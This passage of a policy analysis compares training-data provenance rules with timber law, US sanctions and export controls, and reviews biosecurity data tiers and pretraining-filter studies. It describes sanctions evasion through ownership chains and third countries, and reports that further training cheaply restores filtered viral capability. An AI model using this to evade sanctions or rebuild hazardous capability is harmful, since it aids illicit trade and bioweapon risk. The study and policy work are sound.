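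Chemical tests can help check where timber grew because trees absorb water and minerals from their surroundings. Laboratories measure the proportions of stable isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of elements such as oxygen, and compare them with samples from known places. In 2024 Thomas Mortier and colleagues combined measurements of isotopes and trace elements in 900 samples from eastern Europe, where sanctions had given traders a reason to disguise Russian wood. Their method rejected 40 to 60 per cent of simulated false claims of origin and seldom rejected a true one. Its estimates of where a tree had grown were typically off by about 200 kilometres. Such a test can sometimes detect Russian oak sold as Welsh, but it could not show whether ipê came from a permitted property or from the reserve next door.

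DNA can be more precise than isotopes. For tali, an African hardwood, Mart Vlam and colleagues found in 2018 that genetic markers revealed the region of origin while isotopes did not. DNA can also match a board to an individual stump. At a 2021 trial in Washington state, prosecutors used it to match maple sold to a mill to the stumps of poached trees in a national forest, and put the odds of a coincidence at about 1 in 10^36. But investigators must find the stump to make such a match, and tests of regional origin need a reference collection for each species. Drying and processing can also destroy the DNA.

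Testing where data came from raises different technical problems from testing timber, but regulators would also have to decide how many false claims they are willing to miss.

### Effects on trade

Nobody can measure illegal imports directly, so researchers infer them from trade figures. Jeffrey Prestemon, an economist at the US Forest Service, found in 2015 that the 2008 amendment had reduced imports of hardwood lumber and plywood from countries suspected of illegal logging, and had raised their prices. The amendment coincided with a collapse in American house-building, but weak demand would have lowered prices as well as quantities. Fewer imports at higher prices suggest that some suppliers had withdrawn or become more expensive.

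Wood that one country refuses can go to another. Mauro Masiero, Davide Pettenella and Paolo Cerutti found signs in 2015 of a dual market in tropical timber, with trade moving towards countries with weaker rules. That year, Alison Hoare of the think tank Chatham House concluded that growing demand in countries such as China and India had offset much of the progress against illegal logging. A fall in American or European imports therefore doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in illegal logging. These studies cannot show how much of the shift the laws caused, because Chinese demand would have grown anyway.

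Some of the diverted wood comes back as finished goods. Unlike the European conflict-minerals regulation, the Lacey Act also covers finished goods, so it applied to Lumber Liquidators' flooring even though Chinese factories had made it from Russian oak.

### Objections from importers and small producers

Importers object that no company can know every foreign law on timber, and Gibson's dispute over Indian wood supports them. Agents seized ebony and rosewood in 2011, but in the settlement the American government conceded that there were "questions and inconsistencies" about how Indian rules classified fingerboard blanks. The Journal of Commerce's *Gibson Guitar Settlement Provides Roadmap to Improve Lacey Act* asks how a business could be certain of the law if the government was not.

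The objection has a good answer for criminal penalties, since an importer that took due care commits no crime if it misreads an obscure Indian rule. It is stronger against forfeiture, which due care does not prevent. Gibson could petition for the return of its Indian wood, and the government did not oppose this, but the outcome depended on officials' discretion.

Gibson's chief executive also complained that the government had taken the company's wood without a hearing. Asner, Preston and Ghilain (2012), in *Gibson Guitar, Forfeiture, and the Lacey Act Strike a Dissonant Chord*, reply that owners can contest a seizure in court, where the government must show that the wood is more likely than not forfeitable. They knew of no formal step Gibson had taken to recover its wood in the nine months after the first seizure. But the dispute lasted almost three years, and the government tried to pause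 the civil case to protect its criminal investigation. Such delays make the right to a hearing less useful to a manufacturer that needs the wood that season.

Bills in Congress would have let innocent owners keep their wood, but none passed. Asner and colleagues support forfeiture because it encourages importers to ask about their sources. A defence limited to owners who had made proper checks would preserve much of that incentive, but it would also let illegal wood stay on the market when forged documents passed those checks.

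Small producers object mainly to the cost of proof. A farmer with a few hectares may have no map or formal title. The EU's simplified declaration helps only producers in low-risk countries, so a Brazilian smallholder does not qualify. Mercer notes that a larger European buyer can ask a small supplier for records as soon as the buyer's own duties begin, so the later start date for small firms may not help either.

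The certification company SCS Global Services puts the fall in compliance costs after the Commission's May 2026 review at 75 per cent, in 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*. Even if that is right, an average saving may not reach the smallest suppliers. A buyer can reduce its paperwork by replacing a hundred smallholders with one large estate, whether or not any of the smallholders had cleared forest or broken the law.

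## Sanctions and export controls: strict liability and red flags

American sanctions forbid dealings with listed people and companies, and with most of the economy of a few countries such as Iran. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise a firm for a forbidden payment even if the firm had no idea who was behind it. This is harsher than the law on timber, under which an importer that took due care may lose its wood but commits no offence. Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs most of them, and many of its rules apply only to an exporter that knows where the goods are going or what the customer will do with them, though the Department defines "knows" broadly.

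### What an innocent breach costs

The main sanctions statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Its penalty rules, reprinted by CustomsMobile, allow a civil penalty against anyone who violates the sanctions. Only criminal punishment requires wilfulness, as under the Justice Department's bulk data rule. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. The 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left agencies without the price data they needed for the usual annual increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

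OFAC starts from a base penalty, which depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the firm reported its own breach. A case is egregious mainly if the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, or if its managers knew about the conduct. OFAC also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the firm's characteristics, according to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*.

Suppose a lab hires a labelling firm in Dubai to write new answers to legal questions, makes a single payment, and later learns that a sanctioned businessman owns the firm. The table applies the penalty matrix from OFAC (2025) to a small and a large version of this job.

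| Kind of case | Base penalty | $20,000 job | $500,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | $10,000 | $188,850 |
| Not egregious, not self-reported | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 | $25,000 | $377,700 |
| Egregious, self-reported | Half the statutory maximum | $188,850 | $500,000 |
| Egregious, not self-reported | The statutory maximum | $377,700 | $1,000,000 |

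The schedule amount rises in bands with the value of the transaction. *Appendix A to Part 501* sets $25,000 for a transaction worth between $10,000 and $25,000, and OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) sets the full $377,700 for one worth $200,000 or more. OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for other facts, including the firm's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme. It can also close a case with a warning letter and no penalty.

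Diligence therefore doesn't prevent liability, but it greatly affects the penalty. For the $20,000 job, the highest base penalty is almost 38 times the lowest. A lab like Alder, which asked and believed a lie, would probably be in one of the first two rows, and one like Cedar, which refused the information, in one of the last two.

The discount for self-reporting gives firms a reason to keep checking after a purchase, since they can report only what they find. OFAC set the discount at 50 per cent or more when it adopted its enforcement guidelines. That may not be enough to persuade a firm that cares only about money to report. If reporting halves the penalty, such a firm gains by reporting only when it thinks OFAC has at least an even chance of discovering the breach anyway.

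### Ownership through several companies

OFAC publishes a list of sanctioned people and companies, and most firms use name-matching software to check their customers and suppliers against it. But under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the sanctions also cover any unlisted company if sanctioned people together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly.

The businessman in the example might own half of a holding company in Cyprus, which owns half of another in Singapore, which owns half of the labelling firm in Dubai. Because the sanctions cover the Cypriot company, OFAC counts its whole stake in the Singaporean one, which is then covered too. The same rule extends the sanctions to the labelling firm, though only an eighth of its profits belong to him. None of the three companies is on the list, so the lab's software finds no match. To discover him, the lab would need ownership records from three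 countries, and some of those records may not be public.

He could also take the whole chain out of the rule by selling 1 per cent of the Cypriot company to a nephew, if no other sanctioned person owned a share. The rule measures only ownership, so he might still control the company with his remaining 49 per cent. A formal threshold is easy for honest firms to apply, but it also lets dishonest firms work out how to arrange their ownership to stay below it.

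GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture-capital firm, relied on a formal arrangement of this kind. According to OFAC's enforcement release (2025), GVA's senior managers visited Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch, at his estate in France in 2016 and persuaded him to invest in an American company. They then dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor". The $20 million came from Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership owned by a British Virgin Islands company called Definition Services. A Delaware trust formed in 2017 owned them both.

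OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion, which wrongly concluded that the sanctions did not cover Prosperity because nobody on the list nominally owned half of it. Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* explains that the 50 per cent threshold applies to companies, whereas the sanctions cover a whole trust if a sanctioned person has any interest in it. The opinion also warned that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA nevertheless agreed in December 2018 to move the investment from Prosperity to Definition, tried to sell it in 2019 and 2020, and prepared to distribute the shares in 2021. During both attempted sales, it consulted the nephew as well as the trust's official representative.

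OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, $215,988,868. About $2 million of it was for failing to answer a subpoena fully for 28 months. The other $214 million is exactly twice the combined value of the four dealings ($18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million), although three of them never went through.

GVA's managers had met the real owner, so the case gives little guidance about a firm that honestly misreads an ownership chart. Such a firm would still be liable, but if OFAC found its case non-egregious, the base penalty for four violations could not exceed about $1.5 million. GVA's penalty was more than 140 times that amount because its managers knew who the owner was. A lab that negotiated with a known scraper and then signed the contract with his cousin's company would be in GVA's position, even if the cousin's documents were in order.

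### Reason to know: the Dubai distributor

One part of the Iran sanctions does depend on what the exporter knew. An American company may not send goods to a third country if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer specifically intends them for Iran. The D.C. Circuit interpreted this rule in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al* (2017).

Epsilon, a Californian wholesaler of car stereos, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai, between 2008 and 2012. Asra advertised its ten years in the Iranian market on its English-language website, and every dealer it listed there was in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery on its own site, which visitors opened by clicking on an Iranian flag. Epsilon had also sent one package directly to an address in Tehran in 2008. OFAC closed that case with a warning letter in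 January 2012, and Epsilon sent Asra its last five shipments around that time and in the following months.

Epsilon argued that nobody had shown any of the stereos reached Iran. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, held that OFAC did not have to show this. He reasoned that someone who posts a birthday card to his brother has sent it even if it has not yet arrived. OFAC needed only to prove that Epsilon had reason to know where Asra meant to send the goods, and circumstantial evidence was enough. The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments because everything Asra bought in those years seemed to go to Iran. It left open whether knowing that a distributor sells mainly to Iran would be enough.

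The court sent the part of the case about the last five shipments back to OFAC. Before those shipments, an Asra manager had written to Epsilon about opening a shop in Dubai, and an Epsilon co-owner had promised him the whole Dubai market. Epsilon might have believed that the goods were for the shop. OFAC suspected otherwise but had not explained why. Judge Laurence Silberman would have sent the entire case back, because he thought OFAC's decision was unclear about whether the goods had to arrive for Epsilon to be liable.

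The five shipments were worth $35,629 in total, but they accounted for $1.25 million of OFAC's $4.07 million penalty. OFAC had classed them as egregious because they came after the warning letter, so each carried the maximum penalty at the time, $250,000, including two worth little more than $100. The court told OFAC to recalculate the whole penalty, and Epsilon settled in 2018 for $1.5 million.

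A data rule on this model could penalise a lab for buying from a reseller that it had reason to know dealt in stolen text, even if nobody could prove that any particular file was stolen. That would help where inspection cannot reveal the data's legal status. But the question that the court left open would matter a great deal, because few resellers sell only stolen text. In the earlier example, half of the 50,000 legal answers were genuine.

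### The red-flag procedure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export-control rules. Shipping a controlled item without a required licence can be a civil violation whatever the exporter knew. But many other restrictions, which cover ordinary goods, apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user.

Section 772.1 of the regulations, as quoted by the law-school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, treats "know" and "reason to know" as variants of one term. Knowledge of a circumstance includes positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from "willful avoidance of facts". A firm that ignored facts it knew can therefore meet the definition without the deliberate actions that *Global-Tech* requires,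 so Birch's silent manager would have a much weaker defence.

The words "future occurrence" fill the gap that the Model Penal Code left. Under a similar definition for hazardous data, a lab could "know" about harm that a model it had not yet trained would probably cause. It would still be difficult to prove that anyone at the lab thought the harm was highly probable.

The definition nonetheless requires awareness, so it is narrower than negligence. In 2004 BIS proposed extending it to what a reasonable person would have known and creating a safe harbour for exporters that followed set procedures. The proposal would also have deleted a statement that BIS's red-flag guidance does not change or interpret the regulations (BIS 2004). That statement remains, and the definition still has no reasonable-person test.

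The guidance, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells an exporter to take six steps:

1. **Look for red flags.** BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags are a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination.
2. **Inquire if there is a red flag.** Without one, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. With one, it must ask about the use, the user and the destination.
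3. **"Do not self-blind."** The exporter must not cut off information that would normally reach it, for instance by instructing its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss what a product is for.
4. **Prepare the staff.** What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so there must be a way for warnings to reach senior people who can assess them.
5. **Reassess everything after the inquiry.** If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not and the exporter sells anyway, it risks having had "knowledge" of a violation.
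6. **Refuse, or ask BIS and wait.** An exporter that still has doubts should drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant information, usually in a licence application.

The third step covers buyers that the doctrine of wilful blindness handles badly, such as a lab that tells every vendor in advance never to send source lists. Under BIS's guidance, a policy of avoiding "bad" information does not protect a company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case.

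The fourth step addresses the lab where a manager, an engineer and a lawyer each knew one suspicious fact about the same corpus. BIS says that failing to set up procedures for passing on such facts could itself be self-blinding. It does not simply add the three people's knowledge together. A regulator could check whether the lab had such procedures without reconstructing anyone's beliefs.

The procedure is weak at its second step, because a supplier that lies well may raise no red flag. Alder's reseller sent a signed statement and forty names, and an exporter in a similar position could usually have relied on them. BIS deals with this partly by adding red flags as it learns how buyers hide. Two recent additions are a new customer whose senior managers also run a company on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties, and a new customer that wants an item designed for a company now on the list.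 Labs could look for the same signs when a blacklisted data vendor closes and a new one opens with the same staff. The sixth step also assumes a regulator that will answer questions, but no agency does this for buyers of training data.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names. A listed company could set up an unlisted subsidiary to place its orders. The subsidiary's link to the listed company was a red flag, but it did not automatically trigger the licence requirement.

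BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes as modelled on OFAC's 50 percent rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. BIS also added a twenty-ninth red flag. An exporter that knew a foreign company had a listed owner would have to find out the size of the stake or, if it could not, get any licence that the owner's listing would require.

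The rule lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, though the suspension applied to all countries. Companies had struggled with the ownership checks, and Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised them to use the time to fill the gaps in their information. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. As of December 2026, the rule will return in January unless BIS acts again.

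### Evasion through third countries

Trade statistics from after Russia's invasion of Ukraine give some idea of how much restricted trade is rerouted. In 2023 the economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had risen, especially exports of goods the West no longer allowed into Russia. The extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia. Some of it may have been legitimate, because Central Asian firms that used to buy from Russia needed new suppliers.

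Larger economies were better routes for getting goods into Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute and a group of sanctions experts estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent below their pre-invasion level, with much of the supply coming through China, Hong Kong and Turkey. But researchers at the Bank of Finland reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised the prices of export-controlled goods far more for Russian buyers than for buyers elsewhere.

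The controls therefore seem to have worked partly as a tax. A similar tax on restricted data would probably be lower, because a reseller in a third country can copy a dataset at almost no cost and has no physical goods to ship.

Chinese companies can evade American chip controls by buying resold chips or by renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to restrict such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion through those countries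 but did not estimate in its announcement how much had occurred.

### Lawful customers who lose service

Strict liability can give companies a good reason to refuse lawful business. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 a year from a small charity that works in Syria. If one mistaken payment could lead to a $377,700 penalty, the account is worth keeping only while the yearly chance of that penalty is below about 1 in 378. The bank also has to pay for checks, so it may close the account even when the risk is much lower.

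American charities report this kind of treatment. In a Charity & Security Network survey of 305 non-profits that work abroad, published in 2017, about two thirds had had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. Banks also worry about money-laundering and terrorist-financing laws, and the survey does not separate the effect of those laws from that of sanctions. Regulators sometimes encourage such caution. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* lists "derisking" of customers and transactions among the four compliance steps that BIS recommended to banks in 2024.

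The effect is clearer in medicine, because American sanctions on Iran expressly allow most medical trade. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks and suppliers were avoiding that trade anyway. For example, the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped supplying Iran with dressings for people with a rare disease that blisters the skin, despite the exemptions.

Online services have made similar mistakes with individuals. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had only visited Iran or another sanctioned country, then apologised and restored some of them.

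This evidence does not show how much lawful business sanctions have prevented overall, since nobody records the customers that a bank never accepted. But strict liability would give labs buying data the same incentive to turn away lawful suppliers. A lab strictly liable for every supplier might drop a small archive in Ghana that could not document its holdings, and buy from three large vendors with compliance departments. The archive would lose its customer without having done anything wrong, like the Brazilian smallholders whom timber importers find it easier to replace. A penalty in proportion to the transaction, as in the first row of OFAC's matrix, would weaken this incentive.

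### The exemption for informational materials

A president who wanted to sanction sellers of stolen or hazardous datasets would first have to deal with an exception in the emergency powers act. In 1988, after customs officers seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress passed an amendment sponsored by Representative Howard Berman. It bars the president from using the act to regulate, even indirectly, imports or exports of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress made clear that the exception covers commercial trade and materials in every format. The statute lists publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds as examples.

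Most training data consists of these things. A corpus of foreign newspaper articles or photographs seems to qualify, and the exemption does not depend on whether the seller had any right to them. When President Trump used the act against TikTok in 2020, two federal judges blocked his restrictions, partly because the videos that users shared were informational materials and therefore exempt.

OFAC does not apply the exemption to material that was not fully created when the parties made their deal. The lab that hired the Dubai firm to write new legal answers could not rely on the exemption, but it probably could have if it had bought an existing archive from the same businessman. The Third Circuit accepted OFAC's interpretation in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which concerned an engineer who offered Iranian companies a program containing a database of chemical processes. Annotation work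 would therefore be much easier to sanction than finished datasets.

The statute also withholds the exemption from some exports that the government controls for other reasons, including to stop the spread of weapons. This exclusion might cover a virology dataset sent abroad, but not one that an American lab imported. The Justice Department, whose bulk data rule rests on the same act, reads the exemption as protecting only expressive material, not technical or functional data such as genomic records. On that reading, a president could restrict trade in laboratory measurements, while novels and photographs would stay exempt. Written instructions for growing a virus are both expressive and functional, so lawyers could argue for or against exempting them.

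Commerce's export controls rest on a different statute, but they generally do not apply to published information, including anything a lab can download freely. Congress could avoid both problems with a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying mainly on the danger of a foreign adversary collecting Americans' personal data. A ban on acquiring certain texts would need a different justification, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

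## Which training data would be restricted, and what leaving it out achieves

Congress could pass a law against acquiring or training on certain data, but the law would have to specify which data. Existing law already defines images of child sexual abuse. Researchers have proposed categories of hazardous data and tested how much capability a model loses when its developer leaves that data out.

### Data that is already unlawful to hold

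American federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must know that the person shown is a minor. A lab that unknowingly downloads a few such images among billions of others does not commit this crime, but it may if it keeps them after finding out. The statute gives a defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but this does not cover a lab that finds hundreds.

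A separate statute requires online services to report apparent abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure. But the duty begins only when a service actually knows of the material, and the statute expressly does not require services to search for it. The statute covers companies that provide communication or storage, so it may not apply to a lab that only trains models. A lab that never scans its data has nothing to report, but it could be wilfully blind if it thinks abuse images are very probably present and avoids checking.

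In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images through LAION-5B, a German non-profit's dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Without opening the pictures, he picked out links that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, used a matching service to compare the images with known abuse images, and had a Canadian child-protection centre help confirm the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

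That is about one suspected image in 1.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 items, the size China's technical document calls for, would have had roughly a 1 in 450 chance of including even one. Finding these images takes a targeted search of the whole dataset. Some developers now run such searches, including Amazon, which reports what it finds to the national centre.

LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 links that matched child-protection organisations' lists. Anyone who had downloaded the old version still had it. A lab that trains on an old copy today can hardly claim it had no reason for suspicion, because newspapers around the world reported Thiel's findings.

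British legislation covers the tools as well as the images. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to show what the tool's training data contained. In November 2025 ministers announced an amendment to let authorised developers and charities test whether models can produce such images, because a tester who generated one would otherwise risk committing a crime.

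### Five levels for data about pathogens

Hazardous data has no settled definition. The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data about disease-causing organisms into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could probably do after training on the data. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

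Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses. Level 2 covers data on what makes viruses dangerous to animals, level 3 covers data on what makes them dangerous to people, and level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones. Access becomes harder at each level.

| Level | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
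|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | Users who have proved their identity | The same, plus physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaked copies |
| 3 | Users with approval for a particular purpose | The same, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Users who have passed screening beforehand | The same, plus stricter identity checks and fuller provenance records |

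The secure setting at the top two levels is a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. English researchers already analyse health records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. A lab would never receive a copy of the data, so it could not relabel or resell one. What a model learned from the data could still leave the environment in the model's weights, so the proposal would stop developers from removing the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. These environments would need enough computing power to train AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

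The rules would apply only to newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write them. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification. Private companies would have the same duties as researchers with government grants. Decisions would have a deadline, and scientists could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues included both measures because data-access committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to consider a request. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

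The levels are preliminary and rest on the assumption that a model can do only what closely related data has taught it. Bloomfield and colleagues rate data on how viruses behave as more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, because they think behaviour is hard to predict from sequences. Some models already make such predictions without the extra data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need revising if that approach turns out to work widely. The scheme would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published openly in one country is available in all of them.

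Chatbots learn mostly from text, which the levels hardly cover. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three categories for biological text. Developers would keep the narrowest and most dangerous category out of training data, offer the second only to verified scientists, and have their models always answer questions about the third. BioTIER itself consists of 542 prompts that specialists wrote to test whether a model refuses the right questions, so a developer would still need a way to recognise documents of the narrowest category in a corpus.

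### What legislators have proposed

American proposals on biological data mostly concern storing it and controlling who can use it. In written testimony to the U.S. Congress (2025), Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the five-level proposal, asked legislators to have the White House science office draft a targeted framework for data controls.

The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would pay a national laboratory to build a single entry point to biological data, especially data from federally funded research. The bill authorises $500 million over five years. It calls for stricter safeguards for more sensitive data, and for limits on access by adversarial countries and countries that do not share their own data. It does not forbid training on any data, and it requires the data to be in a format suitable for training AI models, so it could increase the supply of useful biological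 data as well as protect the sensitive part. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, according to NSCEB's one-page summary, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports it and two related bills.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) warns in a memo that pooling data is not enough without rules that open most of it and restrict the sensitive part. RAND, a research organisation, also favours tiered access. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) quotes RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, as being more concerned about open data from universities than about drug companies' data, much of which is already proprietary.

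The proposal closest to a duty on labs comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. In August 2026, Sherwood Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommended a federal office for biological data, wider access controls based on sensitivity, and more transparency from AI developers about the biological data they train on. Greater transparency would fill a gap in existing disclosure laws, but a lab could disclose hazardous data and still train on it.

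Two other bills would apply elsewhere in the chain. One would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to help protect biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data, according to *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026). The other, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers (Fortune, 2026). A similar duty on sellers of hazardous datasets would be harder to enforce, since a buyer can copy the data and pass it on.

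### What a model loses

All these proposals assume that a model trained without the data will lack the capability. Two developers of biological models acted on that assumption before any law required it. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the public, 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, a model that generates proteins. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses. The exclusion only slightly reduced ESM3's performance on other proteins. The Arc Institute did not train an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it is unclear how much of Evo 2's poor performance on those tasks came from the exclusion.

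Later experiments compared matched models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. Many of those documents were presumably harmless. When a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it considered safe, the share removed fell to 4.96 per cent. The two-stage filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

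O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology with both harmful and legitimate uses. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

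The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. However, filtering did not stop the models from answering questions when they were given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data and found no convincing evidence that it helped.

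Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model lost a third of its 8.7-point margin over guessing. That margin was small, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Scores on harmless tasks did not fall significantly.

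Chen and colleagues also found that a good filter is hard to choose in advance. They compared six methods on test documents written by language models. The most accurate method used a large model that needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When they used it only to double-check what a smaller model had flagged, harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

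The UK AI Security Institute took part in the largest test of data filtering in biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict the effects of mutations, scored by how well a model's ranking matched laboratory results (a perfect match would score 1). From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, while filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, filtered models improved about 99 per cent as much as unfiltered ones.

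Filtering thus removed more capability from larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had found the same pattern in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging for regulators, who worry most about the largest models, but commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments.

The protein study also compared narrow filters with broad ones. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. When researchers excluded only some families of viruses, the model got worse mainly on those families. Both results support a short list of restricted data, and the second also supports the assumption behind the five levels. But most of the loss came from a single family, and some others showed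 almost none. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and used a single design.

Further training on the excluded proteins restored performance almost entirely at every model size, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with size, so filtering might last longer in much bigger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, though most protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of O'Brien's long training runs would also cost only about $50, if somebody already had a suitable dataset. A language model can therefore be much more resistant than earlier ones and still be cheap to retrain.

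These experiments measured knowledge and prediction, which are easier and safer to test. None of them measured whether a person could do more harm with the unfiltered model.

### Data bought after the filtering

Developers routinely fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. If a small dataset can restore what filtering removed, a rule that covers only the original training data is not enough.

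Suppose a lab filters its web crawl strictly. A year later, to make the model more useful to hospitals, it buys the 50,000 expert-written virology questions from the earlier example. The purchase is lawful, but it could restore some of the knowledge the filter removed. The lab would have to run the same filter on purchased data, or decide openly to make an exception.

Rules that depend on size, as the EU's template and the American bulk data rule partly do, could miss a small purchase. The 300 million tokens in O'Brien's tests were less than 0.1 per cent of the models' original training data. A small specialist corpus may therefore deserve closer inspection than a general crawl thousands of times its size.

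Checks on a lab's purchases do not help once the lab has published a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and fine-tune it. Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that some developers leave virology data out voluntarily, but others can add it back if it is on the web. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to control access to the models or to the data.

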